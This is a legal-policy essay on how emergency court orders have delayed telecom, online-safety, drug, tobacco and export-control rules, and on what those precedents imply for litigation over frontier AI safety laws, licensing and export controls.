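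Judge John Mendez, who later blocked California's election deepfake law, refused on 23 February 2021 to enjoin the state's net neutrality law. The Daily Journal's *US judge rejects cable industry challenge to state's net neutrality law* (2021) reported that he ruled from the bench because he had too many cases to write an opinion. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Judge Lets California's Net Neutrality Law Take Effect* (2021), he saw no irreparable harm, partly because the law resembled the 2015 federal rules, which the industry had said would not change how it did business. Frontier developers often say they already test their models and manage the risks, and a state could cite those statements to argue that a law requiring such practices would not irreparably harm them.

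In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit affirmed Mendez's decision. Judge Clifford Wallace agreed but complained that companies often appeal injunction rulings to learn what appeals judges think of the case, and that these appeals delay the case and give the companies little guidance. He noted that the lawsuit had made little progress during the appeal, which had lasted nearly a year, and that his court had repeatedly told trial judges not to wait for such appeals. The companies dropped the case a few months later.

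xAI's challenge to California's training-data law has stalled in the same way, but that law is in force, so the delay mainly hurts xAI.

### New York's cheap broadband law

New York's Affordable Broadband Act, passed in April 2021, requires internet providers to offer low-income households a connection for $15 a month, or a faster one for $20. The state comptroller had found that more than a million households had no broadband subscription.

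A federal judge blocked New York's law on broadband prices on 11 June 2021, days before it was due to take effect, holding that federal law overrode it. Because this was a purely legal question, New York agreed to turn the early order into a final judgment so that it could appeal without a trial. This was a sensible way to save time, but the appeal was still slow. The Second Circuit heard *New York State Telecommunications Association, Inc. v. James* (2024) in January 2023 and decided it in April 2024, more than fifteen months later. It reversed the trial judge by two votes to one, reasoning that the FCC had classified broadband as an information service, so it had no power over broadband prices and could not stop states from regulating them.

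Even then, New York did not enforce the law immediately. The FCC had just reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service, which would have let the agency override state price rules. According to the industry's account in the New York State Telecommunications Association's *Application for an Emergency Stay of the Judgment* (2024), the state promised to hold off until 14 days after any court suspended the FCC's new order. That was a better arrangement than California's because the end of the pause did not depend on the companies' next move.

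A court suspended the order on 1 August, and the companies asked the Supreme Court for help the next day. The Court declined to hear the case on 16 December 2024, and the law took effect on 15 January 2025. AT&T then stopped selling its 5G home internet service in New York, which was available to only about 2 percent of residents, according to Community Networks' *States Should Consider Adopting Their Own Affordable Broadband Law* (2025), an article advocating such laws.

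A federal subsidy of up to $30 a month helped many eligible households from the end of 2021 until mid-2024, so not all of them paid full price during the 43-month delay. But families cannot recover the cheap connection they went without in 2021, and the state cannot make the providers pay for having won an order that turned out to be wrong.

### The federal net neutrality rules of 2024

The FCC's 2024 rules were due to take effect on 22 July. Providers challenged them in eight appeals courts, so federal law required a lottery, which sent the case to the Sixth Circuit. That court first delayed the rules by two weeks while it considered the case, then suspended them on 1 August.

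The Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2024) applied the four factors from *Nken* but relied mostly on the first, the likelihood of success on the merits. The judges held that net neutrality was important enough that the FCC needed clear permission from Congress, which it probably lacked. They were lenient on harm. When the FCC objected that the providers had not estimated their costs or identified specific plans that the rules threatened, the judges answered that the FCC itself had said compliance costs might rise. They also declined to weigh those costs against the benefits the FCC expected, reasoning that an agency that probably lacks authority cannot rely on the benefits of using it.

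If a federal agency based an AI safety rule on a general statute, a judge might likewise never consider whether the rule prevented disasters. The agency's estimate of compliance costs, which it must publish in good faith, would be evidence against the rule.

Jonathan Sallet, a former FCC general counsel, argued in *Context, Courts and Commissions* that the Sixth Circuit had blocked the FCC from using a power that Congress clearly meant it to have. His criticism matters less for the outcome because a different panel of three judges set the rules aside on 2 January 2025 in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*. The panel relied on the ordinary meaning of the statute, as Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton had suggested in a separate opinion the previous August, and did not need the major questions doctrine.

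The Sixth Circuit completed both stages in five months because its August order also set a timetable, with briefs due within weeks and a hearing in the autumn. If the Second Circuit had handled New York's law at that speed, the state could have been enforcing it by the end of 2021. A judge who suspends a safety rule can limit the damage from a mistake by setting a similar timetable, and a state that loses should ask for one at once.

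### NetChoice's suits over online safety

Free-speech arguments played little part in the telecommunications cases, but a developer challenging a disclosure law would probably rely on them. The best comparison for that kind of challenge is the long series of lawsuits by NetChoice, the trade association that brought the *Moody* cases and whose members include Google and Meta.

Between June 2021 and June 2025, NetChoice won preliminary injunctions against laws in eight states: Arkansas, California, Florida, Georgia, Mississippi, Ohio, Texas and Utah. Most of the laws restricted minors' use of social media, and two limited how platforms moderate what users post. A judge in Tennessee denied an injunction because NetChoice had not shown irreparable harm, and another judge mostly refused to block a California law on addictive feeds.

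NetChoice's timing was much better than xAI's. In Florida, Texas and Arkansas it got its first injunction the day before the law was due to take effect, and in Mississippi on the day the law was due to start. It had sued Mississippi 24 days earlier, with sworn statements about what its members would have to do. Its early wins in Arkansas and Ohio became permanent when judges struck down both laws in 2025, so neither ever took effect.

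Other wins did not last. In May 2022 the Fifth Circuit lifted the injunction against Texas's content moderation law, and the Supreme Court restored it 20 days later. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit kept the block on a California act's requirement for reports about risks to children but lifted it from the rest of the act. The trial judge blocked the whole act again in March 2025.

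Mississippi's law, the subject of *NetChoice v. Fitch*, requires social media services to verify users' ages, get a parent's consent for minors and try to keep harmful material away from them. After the Fifth Circuit threw out the first injunction under *Moody*, the trial judge issued a second one in June 2025, covering only eight services run by NetChoice's members. On 17 July the Fifth Circuit suspended that order without giving reasons.

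NetChoice asked the Supreme Court to restore the injunction, and on 14 August the Court refused, also without giving reasons. Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately that "the Mississippi law is likely unconstitutional", but he voted to leave it in force, saying without further explanation that NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favoured it "at this time".

Kavanaugh's vote is hard to reconcile with the rule that a likely First Amendment violation is irreparable harm. The most natural explanation is that he thought the companies could bear the law for a while and that the state had a serious interest in protecting children. His vote is encouraging for states that want to defend frontier AI laws, since a state might lose the argument about speech and still keep its law in force during the case. But he spoke only for himself, and he was deciding whether to overrule an appeals court's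 emergency order, which the Supreme Court is reluctant to do.

Bluesky, a smaller social network, blocked users in Mississippi within about a week of the interim ruling, saying it could not justify the cost of compliance and the risk of heavy fines. The ruling therefore affected the public before the courts had reached a final decision on the law.

### Amazon and the European advertising archive

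European courts use a similar test. The party asking for a suspension must have a serious legal argument and need urgent relief to avoid serious and irreparable harm. The judge then weighs the interests on both sides.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish a searchable archive of the advertisements they show, including who paid for each one and how many people saw it. In April 2023 the European Commission classified Amazon's store as one of these platforms. Amazon sued in July and asked the court to suspend the archive requirement, arguing that the archive would reveal confidential information about its advertisers to rivals.

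On 27 September 2023 the president of the EU's General Court partly granted Amazon's request for a suspension. Amazon still had to compile the archive but did not have to publish it. The president refused to suspend a separate duty to offer customers recommendations that are not based on profiling. The order protected information that could not be made secret again once published, while leaving Amazon ready to publish if it lost.

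The Commission appealed, and on 27 March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, restored the duty. He accepted that Amazon had a serious argument and would probably suffer irreparable harm. But Amazon had not shown that publication threatened its survival or long-term growth, and a suspension might delay the law's aims for several years. He thought the public interest in those aims outweighed Amazon's financial interest. Amazon lost its main case in the General Court in November 2025, so the suspension had given it six months' relief from a duty it failed to overturn.

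An American judge could follow the September order in a case over the Illinois audit rule by requiring the audit but delaying its publication until the case ended. The state would still learn what the auditor found. American judges are less likely to adopt the March reasoning, because they usually hold that the public has no interest in enforcing a law that is probably unconstitutional.

### Which features carry over to frontier AI

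Frontier developers replace their products much faster than telephone companies replaced their networks. If a new leading model appears every six months, a delay as long as New York's 43 months would cover seven generations. New York's law was still useful when it took effect, since a household that needed cheap broadband in 2021 probably still needed it in 2025. A risk summary for a model that nobody still uses is much less useful, and a threshold of 10^26 operations may mean something quite different after such a delay. The Eighth Circuit reasoned in 1996 that parties can easily adjust later if a suspended rule turns out to be valid. That reasoning works badly for rules about particular models, but better for a general duty such as publishing a safety framework, which a developer can do a year late.

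The second injunction against Mississippi's online platform law covered eight services and left the law in force for all others. Because a frontier law would regulate so few companies, an order limited to the plaintiffs would suspend it almost completely if the five or six largest developers sued together, even though *CASA* restricts universal injunctions. The 1996 telecommunications rules also had wealthy private supporters, who expected to make money by entering the market and could oppose a stay with their own evidence. Most of the people protected by safety rules don't know they are at risk, so the state has to provide nearly all the evidence for those rules.

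The clearest difference is that the United States has no specialised federal agency for frontier AI. Courts suspended both sets of FCC rules because the agency had probably exceeded its powers, an argument that does not work against the three state laws. The lack of an agency also makes it harder for the federal government to override those laws by regulation. The executive order of December 2025 told the FCC to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. But courts held in the California and New York broadband cases that an agency with no power to regulate a subject cannot forbid states to regulate it, and Congress has not given the FCC any clear power over AI developers. Those rulings bind courts in the two circuits that issued them, which cover California and New York, unless the Supreme Court rules otherwise.

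## How early court orders affected drug and tobacco rules

Drug and tobacco rules are closer to AI safety rules than the telecommunications rules were, which dealt mostly with money and access to services. Governments justify drug and tobacco rules by the illness and death they are meant to prevent. Since the 1960s, companies have challenged these rules before enforcement began, and judges have had to decide whether a danger to health justifies keeping a rule in force during the case.

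### Labels and inspections

In 1962 Congress required drug makers to print a medicine's generic name on its label in type at least half as large as the brand name. It wanted doctors and patients to see that many well-known brands were the same as cheaper drugs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then required the generic name every time the brand name appeared. Thirty-seven manufacturers sued, along with a trade association whose members made more than 90 percent of the country's prescription drugs. An appeals court held that they had sued too early.

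In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let drug companies challenge a labeling rule before the government enforced it. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that the companies had to either replace their labels and destroy printed stock, or keep using the old labels and risk criminal penalties. The only question was what Congress had meant, and waiting would not make that clearer.

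The government warned that early suits would delay enforcement of health laws. Harlan answered that the companies had not asked for a stay. If they had, he thought a court would surely refuse if the government showed that delay would be "detrimental to the public health or safety". He also expected a single early suit to speed up enforcement, because a government victory would bind most of the industry at once.

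On the same day, the Court refused to hear a similar challenge in *Toilet Goods Association v. Gardner* (1967). Cosmetics makers generally needed FDA certificates for the colour additives in their products, and they objected to a rule that let the agency suspend certification for a company that denied inspectors free access to its factories, processes and formulae. Harlan thought the case premature because nobody knew whether or why the FDA would order an inspection, and the companies did not have to do anything in advance. A company that turned an inspector away could promptly challenge the suspension.

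A legislature could use this difference. The Illinois audit requirement resembles the labelling rule because a developer must hire an auditor and prepare its records before the state enforces anything. If a state instead let officials inspect a developer's safety testing when they saw a reason to, a federal court might tell the developer to wait for an actual inspection before suing. The court would be less likely to do so if refusing an inspector meant switching off a leading model, because Harlan relied on how little a cosmetics company stood to lose by refusing.

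### Picture warnings on cigarettes

Harlan's prediction about public health has not held up well when a company claims that a rule violates its right to free speech. In June 2009 Congress ordered picture warnings on the top half of the front and back of every cigarette pack. Two years later the FDA chose nine images, including a man exhaling smoke through a hole in his throat, and required companies to use them starting in September 2012.

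Five tobacco companies sued over the FDA's graphic cigarette warnings in August 2011, and Judge Richard Leon in Washington, DC, granted a preliminary injunction that November. He thought the images were meant to provoke emotion rather than convey facts, so he applied strict scrutiny. In August 2012 the D.C. Circuit struck down the images 2–1 under the less strict *Central Hudson* test. It held that the FDA had not provided "a shred of evidence" that the images would directly reduce smoking. The FDA had estimated that they would lower the smoking rate by 0.088 percentage points, and had conceded that such estimates were hard to distinguish from zero.

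That estimate amounted to roughly 200,000 fewer smokers, a large benefit if it were real. A state defending an AI safety rule would have the same difficulty.

The FDA still had to require picture warnings after the ruling, because the Sixth Circuit had upheld Congress's basic requirement for them in a separate case. The agency decided in 2013 to start again, but it took so long that health groups sued in 2016, which they could do because Congress had set a deadline. Judge Indira Talwani in Boston ruled in 2018 that the delay was unreasonable and later ordered the FDA to finish by March 2020.

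The FDA issued the second rule in March 2020, with eleven warnings and realistic illustrations. It now justified the warnings as a way to help the public understand the health risks, rather than as a way to reduce smoking, and it had tested them on thousands of people. Tobacco companies sued again, this time in Texas. Judge Campbell Barker postponed the start date, at first because both sides asked him to during the pandemic, and then several more times. He struck down the rule in December 2022.

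The Fifth Circuit reversed Barker in March 2024. It held that a picture can be factual and uncontroversial even if it frightens people, so the lenient *Zauderer* test applied, and the warnings passed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal that November. The FDA planned to start enforcement in December 2025, but in January 2025 Barker suspended the rule again, this time because the FDA had required eleven warnings and Congress had listed only nine. American packs still carried the text warnings Congress wrote in 1984.

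The table divides the time between the 2009 law and Barker's last order by the main cause of delay in each period.

| Period | Main reason the warnings were not in use | Months |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 to September 2012 | FDA wrote the first rule and gave companies time to prepare | 39 |
| September 2012 to March 2013 | D.C. Circuit had struck down the first images | 6 |
| March 2013 to March 2020 | FDA prepared a second rule | 84 |
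| March 2020 to June 2021 | Companies had time to prepare | 15 |
| June 2021 to December 2022 | Judge postponed the rule during the case | 18 |
| December 2022 to March 2024 | Judge had struck down the rule, wrongly according to the Fifth Circuit | 15 |
| March 2024 to January 2025 | Companies appealed again, and FDA gave them time to prepare | 10 |

Interim rulings account for only about a tenth of the delay to graphic cigarette warnings up to January 2025. The 2011 injunction caused none of it, because the D.C. Circuit struck down the images about four weeks before they were due to take effect. The longest delay came after that decision, when the FDA took seven years to write a replacement rule. Postponements in Texas then delayed the new rule by about 18 months, though the Fifth Circuit later found it constitutional. A court loss can stop a safety rule for much longer than the court's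 order lasts if the agency is slow to try again.

The FDA did better in court once it claimed less for its rules. A state that defends a safety framework law as a way to inform the public has to show that people will learn something from it, but if the state says the law prevents disasters, a judge may ask for evidence that it does. The public-information argument is weaker for AI than for tobacco, because developers and critics dispute how dangerous frontier models are, while nobody now disputes that smoking causes cancer. In the state's favor, developers write their own safety frameworks and do not have to print a government message on their products.

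### Two quick cases about drug prices

In May 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services required television advertisements for most prescription drugs to state the list price. Three drug companies and an advertisers' association sued on 14 June. Judge Amit Mehta set the rule aside on 8 July, the evening before it was due to take effect. He held that the department's general power to run Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, did not extend to drug advertising, so he did not need to consider the companies' free speech claim. The D.C. Circuit upheld his decision in 2020.

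The trial court decided the whole case in 24 days, about as long as many requests for a preliminary injunction take. A federal agency that wrote AI disclosure rules under a similarly general statute could lose just as fast, and because the ruling would be a final judgment, the agency would have no later trial in which to defend the rules.

A 2022 law told Medicare to negotiate prices for some expensive drugs, and the makers of the first ten had to sign agreements by 1 October 2023. The US Chamber of Commerce and several local chambers asked a federal judge in Ohio for a preliminary injunction to stop the programme. Judge Michael Newman refused on 29 September. He reasoned that no company has to sell to Medicare, so the chambers were unlikely to show that the programme violated their members' rights. The first negotiated prices would not apply until 2026, which also made it hard to show an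 emergency. The companies signed, and the prices took effect in January 2026 as planned.

Governments could use the same approach for AI by making safety tests a condition of selling to public agencies. Developers would find such a condition harder to block in court than a rule for everyone, because they could avoid the tests by giving up those customers. The condition would have less influence on developers that do little government business, and it could still violate the Constitution if it were unrelated to the purchase.

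### Mifepristone and suits for stricter rules

The companies in these cases wanted less regulation, but opponents of abortion have used the same emergency procedures to seek more regulation of mifepristone, which is used with a second drug in most American abortions. The FDA approved mifepristone in 2000 under special safety conditions and relaxed them in 2016. It stopped enforcing the requirement to dispense the drug in person in 2021 and formally removed it in 2023, so providers can now prescribe the drug online and mail it.

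A group of doctors sued in Texas in November 2022 over the FDA's approval of mifepristone. On 7 April 2023 Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk suspended the approval, which was then more than 22 years old, but delayed the effect of his order for a week. On the same day a federal judge in Washington State ordered the FDA not to reduce access to the drug in 17 states. The Fifth Circuit kept the approval in place but suspended the FDA's later loosening of restrictions on the drug. On 21 April the Supreme Court put the whole Texas order on hold during the appeals, so the drug stayed available on the existing terms.

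The Court ended that case in June 2024, ruling unanimously in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* that the doctors lacked standing. They did not prescribe mifepristone, the FDA did not require them to do anything, and their claims that they would have to treat patients with complications were too speculative. The litigation had lasted 19 months, and the justices never decided whether the FDA had acted lawfully.

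After the doctors' challenge failed, states brought their own. Louisiana sued in October 2025 over the 2023 change. On 7 April 2026, Judge David Joseph agreed that the change was probably unlawful but declined to block it, and he paused the case while the FDA reviewed the drug's safety, according to The Daily Signal. He also found irreparable harm, so the state lost only on the balance of equities and the public interest.

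On 1 May the Fifth Circuit reinstated the in-person requirement for the whole country. In *State of Louisiana v. Food & Drug Administration*, Judge Kyle Duncan (2026) held that Louisiana had standing because the federal rule interfered with its abortion ban and because it had paid $92,000 in medical bills for two women who needed emergency care. He also faulted the FDA for no longer requiring prescribers to report most complications, then treating the small number of reports as evidence that the drug was safe. An AI regulator that stopped requiring incident reports and then cited the lack of reports as evidence of safety would be open to the same criticism.

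The manufacturers, Danco and GenBioPro, went to the Supreme Court the next day. The Court suspended the Fifth Circuit's order on 14 May in *Danco Laboratories, LLC v. Louisiana* (2026), without giving reasons. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, objecting that the companies had spent only three of more than 80 pages on irreparable harm. He also doubted that the order would affect them. He reasoned that the FDA had ignored its own in-person requirement from 2021 to 2023 and could do so again, and that under *Heckler* a court probably could not make it enforce the rule.

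His argument is a problem for anyone who wants judges to tighten AI rules. If a court strikes down a lenient federal rule, the stricter one that replaces it still depends on the agency that wanted leniency. The FDA did not defend the 2023 change on its merits in the Fifth Circuit and took no position at the Supreme Court, according to Goodwin's *Supreme Court Stays Fifth Circuit Order Banning Telehealth Prescribing and Mail Dispensing* (2026) and Alito's dissent. The manufacturers had joined the case to defend the change.

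The Fifth Circuit heard the appeal on 9 September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court hears arguments in case on access to mail-order abortion*, 2026). The judges closely questioned Louisiana's standing (Law360, *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit*), which the FDA had disputed in its *Defendants Response Brief* (2026). A list of filings kept by Georgetown Law shows no decision by 1 October. A week later, the FDA told the trial judge that its review would continue into 2027, which angered opponents of abortion (CBS News, *FDA's abortion pill safety review continuing into next year*). The agency expects to finish by March (Law360, *FDA Expects Mifepristone Safety Review Results By March*), about 18 months after the review began.

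Missouri, Idaho and Kansas are pursuing a similar suit over mifepristone in St. Louis, and they cited the Fifth Circuit's May ruling to support their own standing, according to Mealey's' *3 States Say 5th Circuit Ruling In Mifepristone Case Supports Arguments* (2026). In July a federal judge in Virginia ruled for an abortion provider that wanted fewer restrictions on the drug, as Talking Points Memo's *Federal Judge Rules That FDA’s Mifepristone Restrictions Are Excessive, Unscientific and Unlawful* reported. An agency that licensed AI models could also face some lawsuits seeking tighter rules and others seeking looser ones.

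Outsiders could get into court more easily under a licensing system. Today, a group that thinks a model is dangerous can challenge only the federal government's inaction, which judges rarely review. If an agency had approved the model, the group could ask a judge to suspend the approval. It would still need standing, but a state that had paid to repair public computers after an attack by a licensed AI agent could make an argument much like Louisiana's in the mifepristone litigation. The mifepristone cases suggest that such a suit could win early orders and still change little, since the Supreme Court suspended both of the early orders in those cases.

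### Why courts rarely order a drug onto the market

Emergency suits over the FDA's drug approval requirement almost never succeed. Since 1938 it has been illegal to sell a new drug across state lines without first satisfying the agency's requirements, and since 1962 the agency has had to approve each drug as safe and effective. A company can appeal a refusal to a federal court of appeals, but suspending the refusal would not help, because the drug would still lack approval. To get the drug to market, the court would have to order the sale of a product that experts had not found safe.

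Drug companies seldom sue the FDA to get a drug approved, because they will need the agency to approve their next drug and another clinical trial is often a surer way to get approval. Anthropic had a similar reason not to sue the Commerce Department over its two models.

Dying patients have sued for access to unapproved drugs, since they have less to lose. In 1975 a federal judge in Oklahoma ordered the FDA to let a cancer patient import laetrile, an unapproved and ineffective remedy made from apricot kernels. He later extended the order to other terminally ill patients. The Supreme Court held unanimously in 1979 that the drug law has no exception for the terminally ill. The Oklahoma order shows that a judge can force access to an unapproved product for years, but it only helped individual patients obtain the drug and did not open the general market.

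In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*, a patient group argued that terminally ill people had a constitutional right to buy drugs that had passed the first stage of human testing. That stage usually involves a few dozen people and shows only that a drug is safe enough for further trials. Abigail Burroughs's father founded the group. She died of cancer in 2001, aged 21, after failing to obtain two experimental drugs. A D.C. Circuit panel sided with the group in 2006 by two votes to one. The full court reversed that ruling in August 2007 by eight votes to two, holding that the Constitution gives patients no fundamental right to unproven drugs, and left the balance between risk and access to Congress. Congress created a limited route to such drugs in 2018.

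If terminally ill patients have no right to a drug that might save them, a business would be unlikely to win a right to an unlicensed AI model, because its losses would be financial and it could usually use another model.

### When the product is already on sale

Approval requirements work less smoothly for products that are already on sale. Electronic cigarettes had been sold for years before the FDA brought them under its tobacco rules in 2016, and the agency let most of them stay on the market while it considered applications. In September 2021 it refused to authorize flavoured liquids made by Triton, a small Texas company. The Fifth Circuit suspended the refusal the next month, and the full court later ruled for the company. The Supreme Court unanimously set aside that ruling in April 2025, three and a half years after the refusal.

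The court could help Triton because its products were already for sale. Suspending the refusal made its application pending again, and the FDA had generally tolerated sales of products with pending applications. A developer would have the same opportunity if an AI licensing law covered models that people already use. A legislature could mostly avoid this by applying the requirement only to models first released after a fixed date, so that a refusal would not take away a model customers already had.

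The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug about ten months after it accepts the application. A review that long would outlast a leading AI model that is replaced after six months. But a company can begin human trials 30 days after it submits its plans unless the FDA objects. A similar deadline for an AI agency would give developers much less reason to go to court, though the agency would need enough staff to evaluate a model in a month.

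### Whether a model is more like a film or a drug

Unlike a drug company, an AI developer can argue that a licence to release its model is a licence to speak, if the model's answers or weights count as speech. Maryland once required cinemas to get a censorship board's approval for every film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down that system because it gave exhibitors too little procedural protection. Under the ruling, a censor must quickly approve a film or go to court, must prove there that the film is not protected speech, and can hold it back only briefly before a judge decides.

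The *Freedman* conditions would reverse the advantage that licensing gives a government. The regulator would have to persuade a judge to block a release, and if it moved too slowly, the release would go ahead. A developer that was likely to win its speech argument could also expect a preliminary injunction against the whole licensing law.

The state would answer that it is licensing what a model can do rather than what it says. An agent that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous whatever opinions it expresses. The Supreme Court has been less strict about licences that don't depend on content. In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), it let a Colorado city license adult bookshops under neutral criteria, without requiring faster judicial review than usual. A licence based on whether a model could carry out cyberattacks would fit that decision better than one based on whether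 its answers were harmful or misleading. Biological weapons are a harder case, because the danger may lie in the written instructions.

The FDA already regulates some products that deliver only information. In November 2013 it told the genetic testing company 23andMe to stop selling its health reports without authorization. Some lawyers thought the First Amendment protected the reports, but the company stopped providing them to new customers, worked with the agency, and got its first authorization in 2015. The episode shows that premarket review of information can work in practice, but no court tested the speech argument, so it doesn't settle whether such review is constitutional.

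The argument that models are speech is probably stronger for a developer that wants to publish its weights than for one that sells access to a model on its own computers. Publishing is a familiar form of speech, while a hosted agent that books flights or edits files looks more like a service. A legislature that expected a lawsuit could write separate licensing rules for published weights and hosted agents, so that a judge who blocked the first would have no reason to suspend the second.

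## Emergency challenges to export and national-security controls

The argument that software is speech goes back to the 1990s, when federal officials classed encryption programs as munitions and required a licence to put them online. The Fable and Mythos letter of June 2026 also relied on export law, and a company seeking an emergency order against such controls starts at a large disadvantage.

### Why export law favours the government

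A company that objects to a federal agency's decision normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act. The judge can consider whether the agency misread its statute or ignored evidence, and can suspend the decision under Section 705. With two exceptions, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's actions under it from ordinary judicial review and from the usual procedures for making rules. A similar exemption dates back to the Export Administration Act of 1979, which the National Academies described as the only major export statute to have one.

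A company can still claim that an agency acted ultra vires, meaning beyond its legal powers, but it rarely wins. Commerce had twice accused FedEx of carrying goods abroad without the required licences, and FedEx paid $370,000 and then $500,000 to settle. FedEx later sued to stop Commerce from penalizing it for unknowingly helping with illegal exports. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (Millett, 2022), the D.C. Circuit held that FedEx had to show that the agency had "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand", not just that it had made an ordinary legal mistake.

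Eleven days later the same court applied this test to a request for a preliminary injunction. Commerce had put Changji Esquel, a textile company in China's Xinjiang region, on its Entity List of foreign organizations that generally cannot receive American exports, alleging that it used forced labour by Muslim minorities. The company denied this. It argued that Congress had told Commerce to list organizations over weapons, terrorism and similar threats, but not over human rights. Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, replied that another clause lets Commerce take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the act, whose aims include protecting human rights.

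Judge Katsas, one of the D.C. Circuit judges who ruled against Anthropic in 2026, went much further. He doubted that a company can bring an ultra vires claim over Commerce's breach of its own regulations, and he declined to examine the evidence of forced labour. He also gave no weight to a pending bill that would have added human rights to the instruction, although Changji argued that the bill would be unnecessary if Commerce already had the power.

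This reasoning would defeat most of the arguments against the Fable letter. The objections that Commerce stretched a rule about military intelligence, and that remote use of a model does not "release" its technology, rest largely on Commerce's own regulations and guidance. Whether the model's weakness was serious is a question of fact. After *Changji*, even the remote-access bill the House passed in January would be weak evidence that Commerce lacked the power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the legal framework for the letter "facially plausible", and a plausible reading of the statute is usually enough to defeat an ultra vires claim.

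The Supreme Court has given developers little reason to hope that *Loper Bright*, which told judges to interpret statutes for themselves, has made ultra vires claims easier to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), a dispute over a licence to store nuclear waste, the Court repeated the D.C. Circuit's comparison of such a claim to a Hail Mary pass, the desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

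Constitutional claims are the main way around the exemption. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a man the CIA had fired for being gay pursue constitutional claims, even though the agency's statute ruled out ordinary review. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) described such a claim as about the only way for an exporter to get into court.

Judges tend to accept the government's predictions about security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully through international law. Officials predicted that such help would free resources for violence, and the Court did not demand hard proof.

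The government can also show a judge classified evidence that the other side never sees. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that Ralls was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the rest. Secrecy would hurt an AI developer less in a dispute over what its model can do, which the developer can test itself, than in one over officials' claim that a foreign spy agency was already using the model, which the developer could not check.

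### Encryption software in the 1990s

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the program, a paper about it and his instructions in plain English. He sued in February 1995. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. In August 1997 she barred officials from enforcing the export rules against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. Fifteen days later she suspended the order so the government could appeal.

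The Ninth Circuit expedited the appeal but did not rule until May 1999. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Fletcher (1999) held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code also operates a machine, but she did not think this removed its protection as speech.

The licensing rules did not meet the conditions that *Freedman* sets for film censors. Commerce had to decide an application within 90 days or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and a rejected applicant could not go to court. So the bar on judicial review, the government's best protection against an ordinary lawsuit, helped make the rules unconstitutional. The 2018 act has a similar bar, and a developer that wanted to publish a model's code could make the same argument against it.

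In September 1999 the White House announced a looser encryption policy, and two weeks later the Ninth Circuit withdrew Fletcher's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). The new policy became a rule in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let anyone post most open encryption source code online without review if they sent the agency the web address or a copy. The Ninth Circuit then returned the case to Patel without rehearing it.

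Bernstein continued because he thought the new rules were still too strict. Patel dismissed the case in 2003, for lack of standing according to the Clearinghouse. According to Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, she dismissed it as unripe after the government backed away from its regulations at a hearing. The litigation had lasted more than eight years and produced an injunction that was in effect for 15 days.

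Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a licence, but needed one to post the same code online. In *Junger v. Daley*, Martin (2000) held for the Sixth Circuit that source code is protected speech. Because code also performs functions, he applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the danger is real and that its rule will reduce it. He added that national security can outweigh the right to speak. The court did not decide whether the export rules met this standard, because Commerce had just changed them.

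The lawsuits by Bernstein and Junger only partly explain the new policy. The agency said it wanted to promote electronic commerce and protect privacy, and it worried that European firms might soon be able to export more freely than American ones. Still, the exception for open source code covered almost exactly what the two professors wanted to do. The government gave up the part of the rule that was easiest to attack as censorship but kept much of the rest, including licence requirements for many exports to foreign governments.

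Officials have ended other export cases by narrowing a restriction. The State Department told a company that it would stop routinely refusing its export licences, and the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the company's appeal as moot. The Second Circuit (2020) threw out a speech challenge to arms-export licensing because the rules no longer threatened the plaintiff. A government that expects to lose can therefore avoid a precedent that would limit it later. Legion's suit over the Fable letter ended the same way.

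EFF, the digital rights group that supported the encryption challenges, argued in June 2026 that restrictions on AI models raise the same free-speech concerns. The encryption rulings only partly support this argument, because they relied on evidence that programmers read source code to understand ideas, and nobody reads billions of model weights that way. Researchers do study weights to learn how models work, so a developer that published weights for research would have some evidence like Bernstein's. The rulings do not help a developer that only sells access to a model and publishes no code, though it could argue that its customers have a right to receive the model's answers.

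### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas group, put design files for a plastic pistol online in 2013, and people downloaded them more than 100,000 times within days. The State Department told the group to remove the files because posting them might be an unlicensed export. The group sued in May 2015, and that August Judge Robert Pitman denied a preliminary injunction.

The Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal to grant an injunction in 2016 by two votes to one, without deciding whether the files were speech. The majority reasoned that wrongly refusing an injunction would delay the group's publication until the end of the case, while wrongly granting one would put the files online permanently and make a later government victory worthless. Judge Edith Jones dissented because she saw a serious restriction on lawful speech.

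The majority's comparison applies directly to published AI model weights. The judge needs only to accept that the danger is real and that publication is permanent, without estimating the chance of a disaster. The government's argument would be much weaker for a hosted model, because a developer that restores access can switch it off again if it loses the case.

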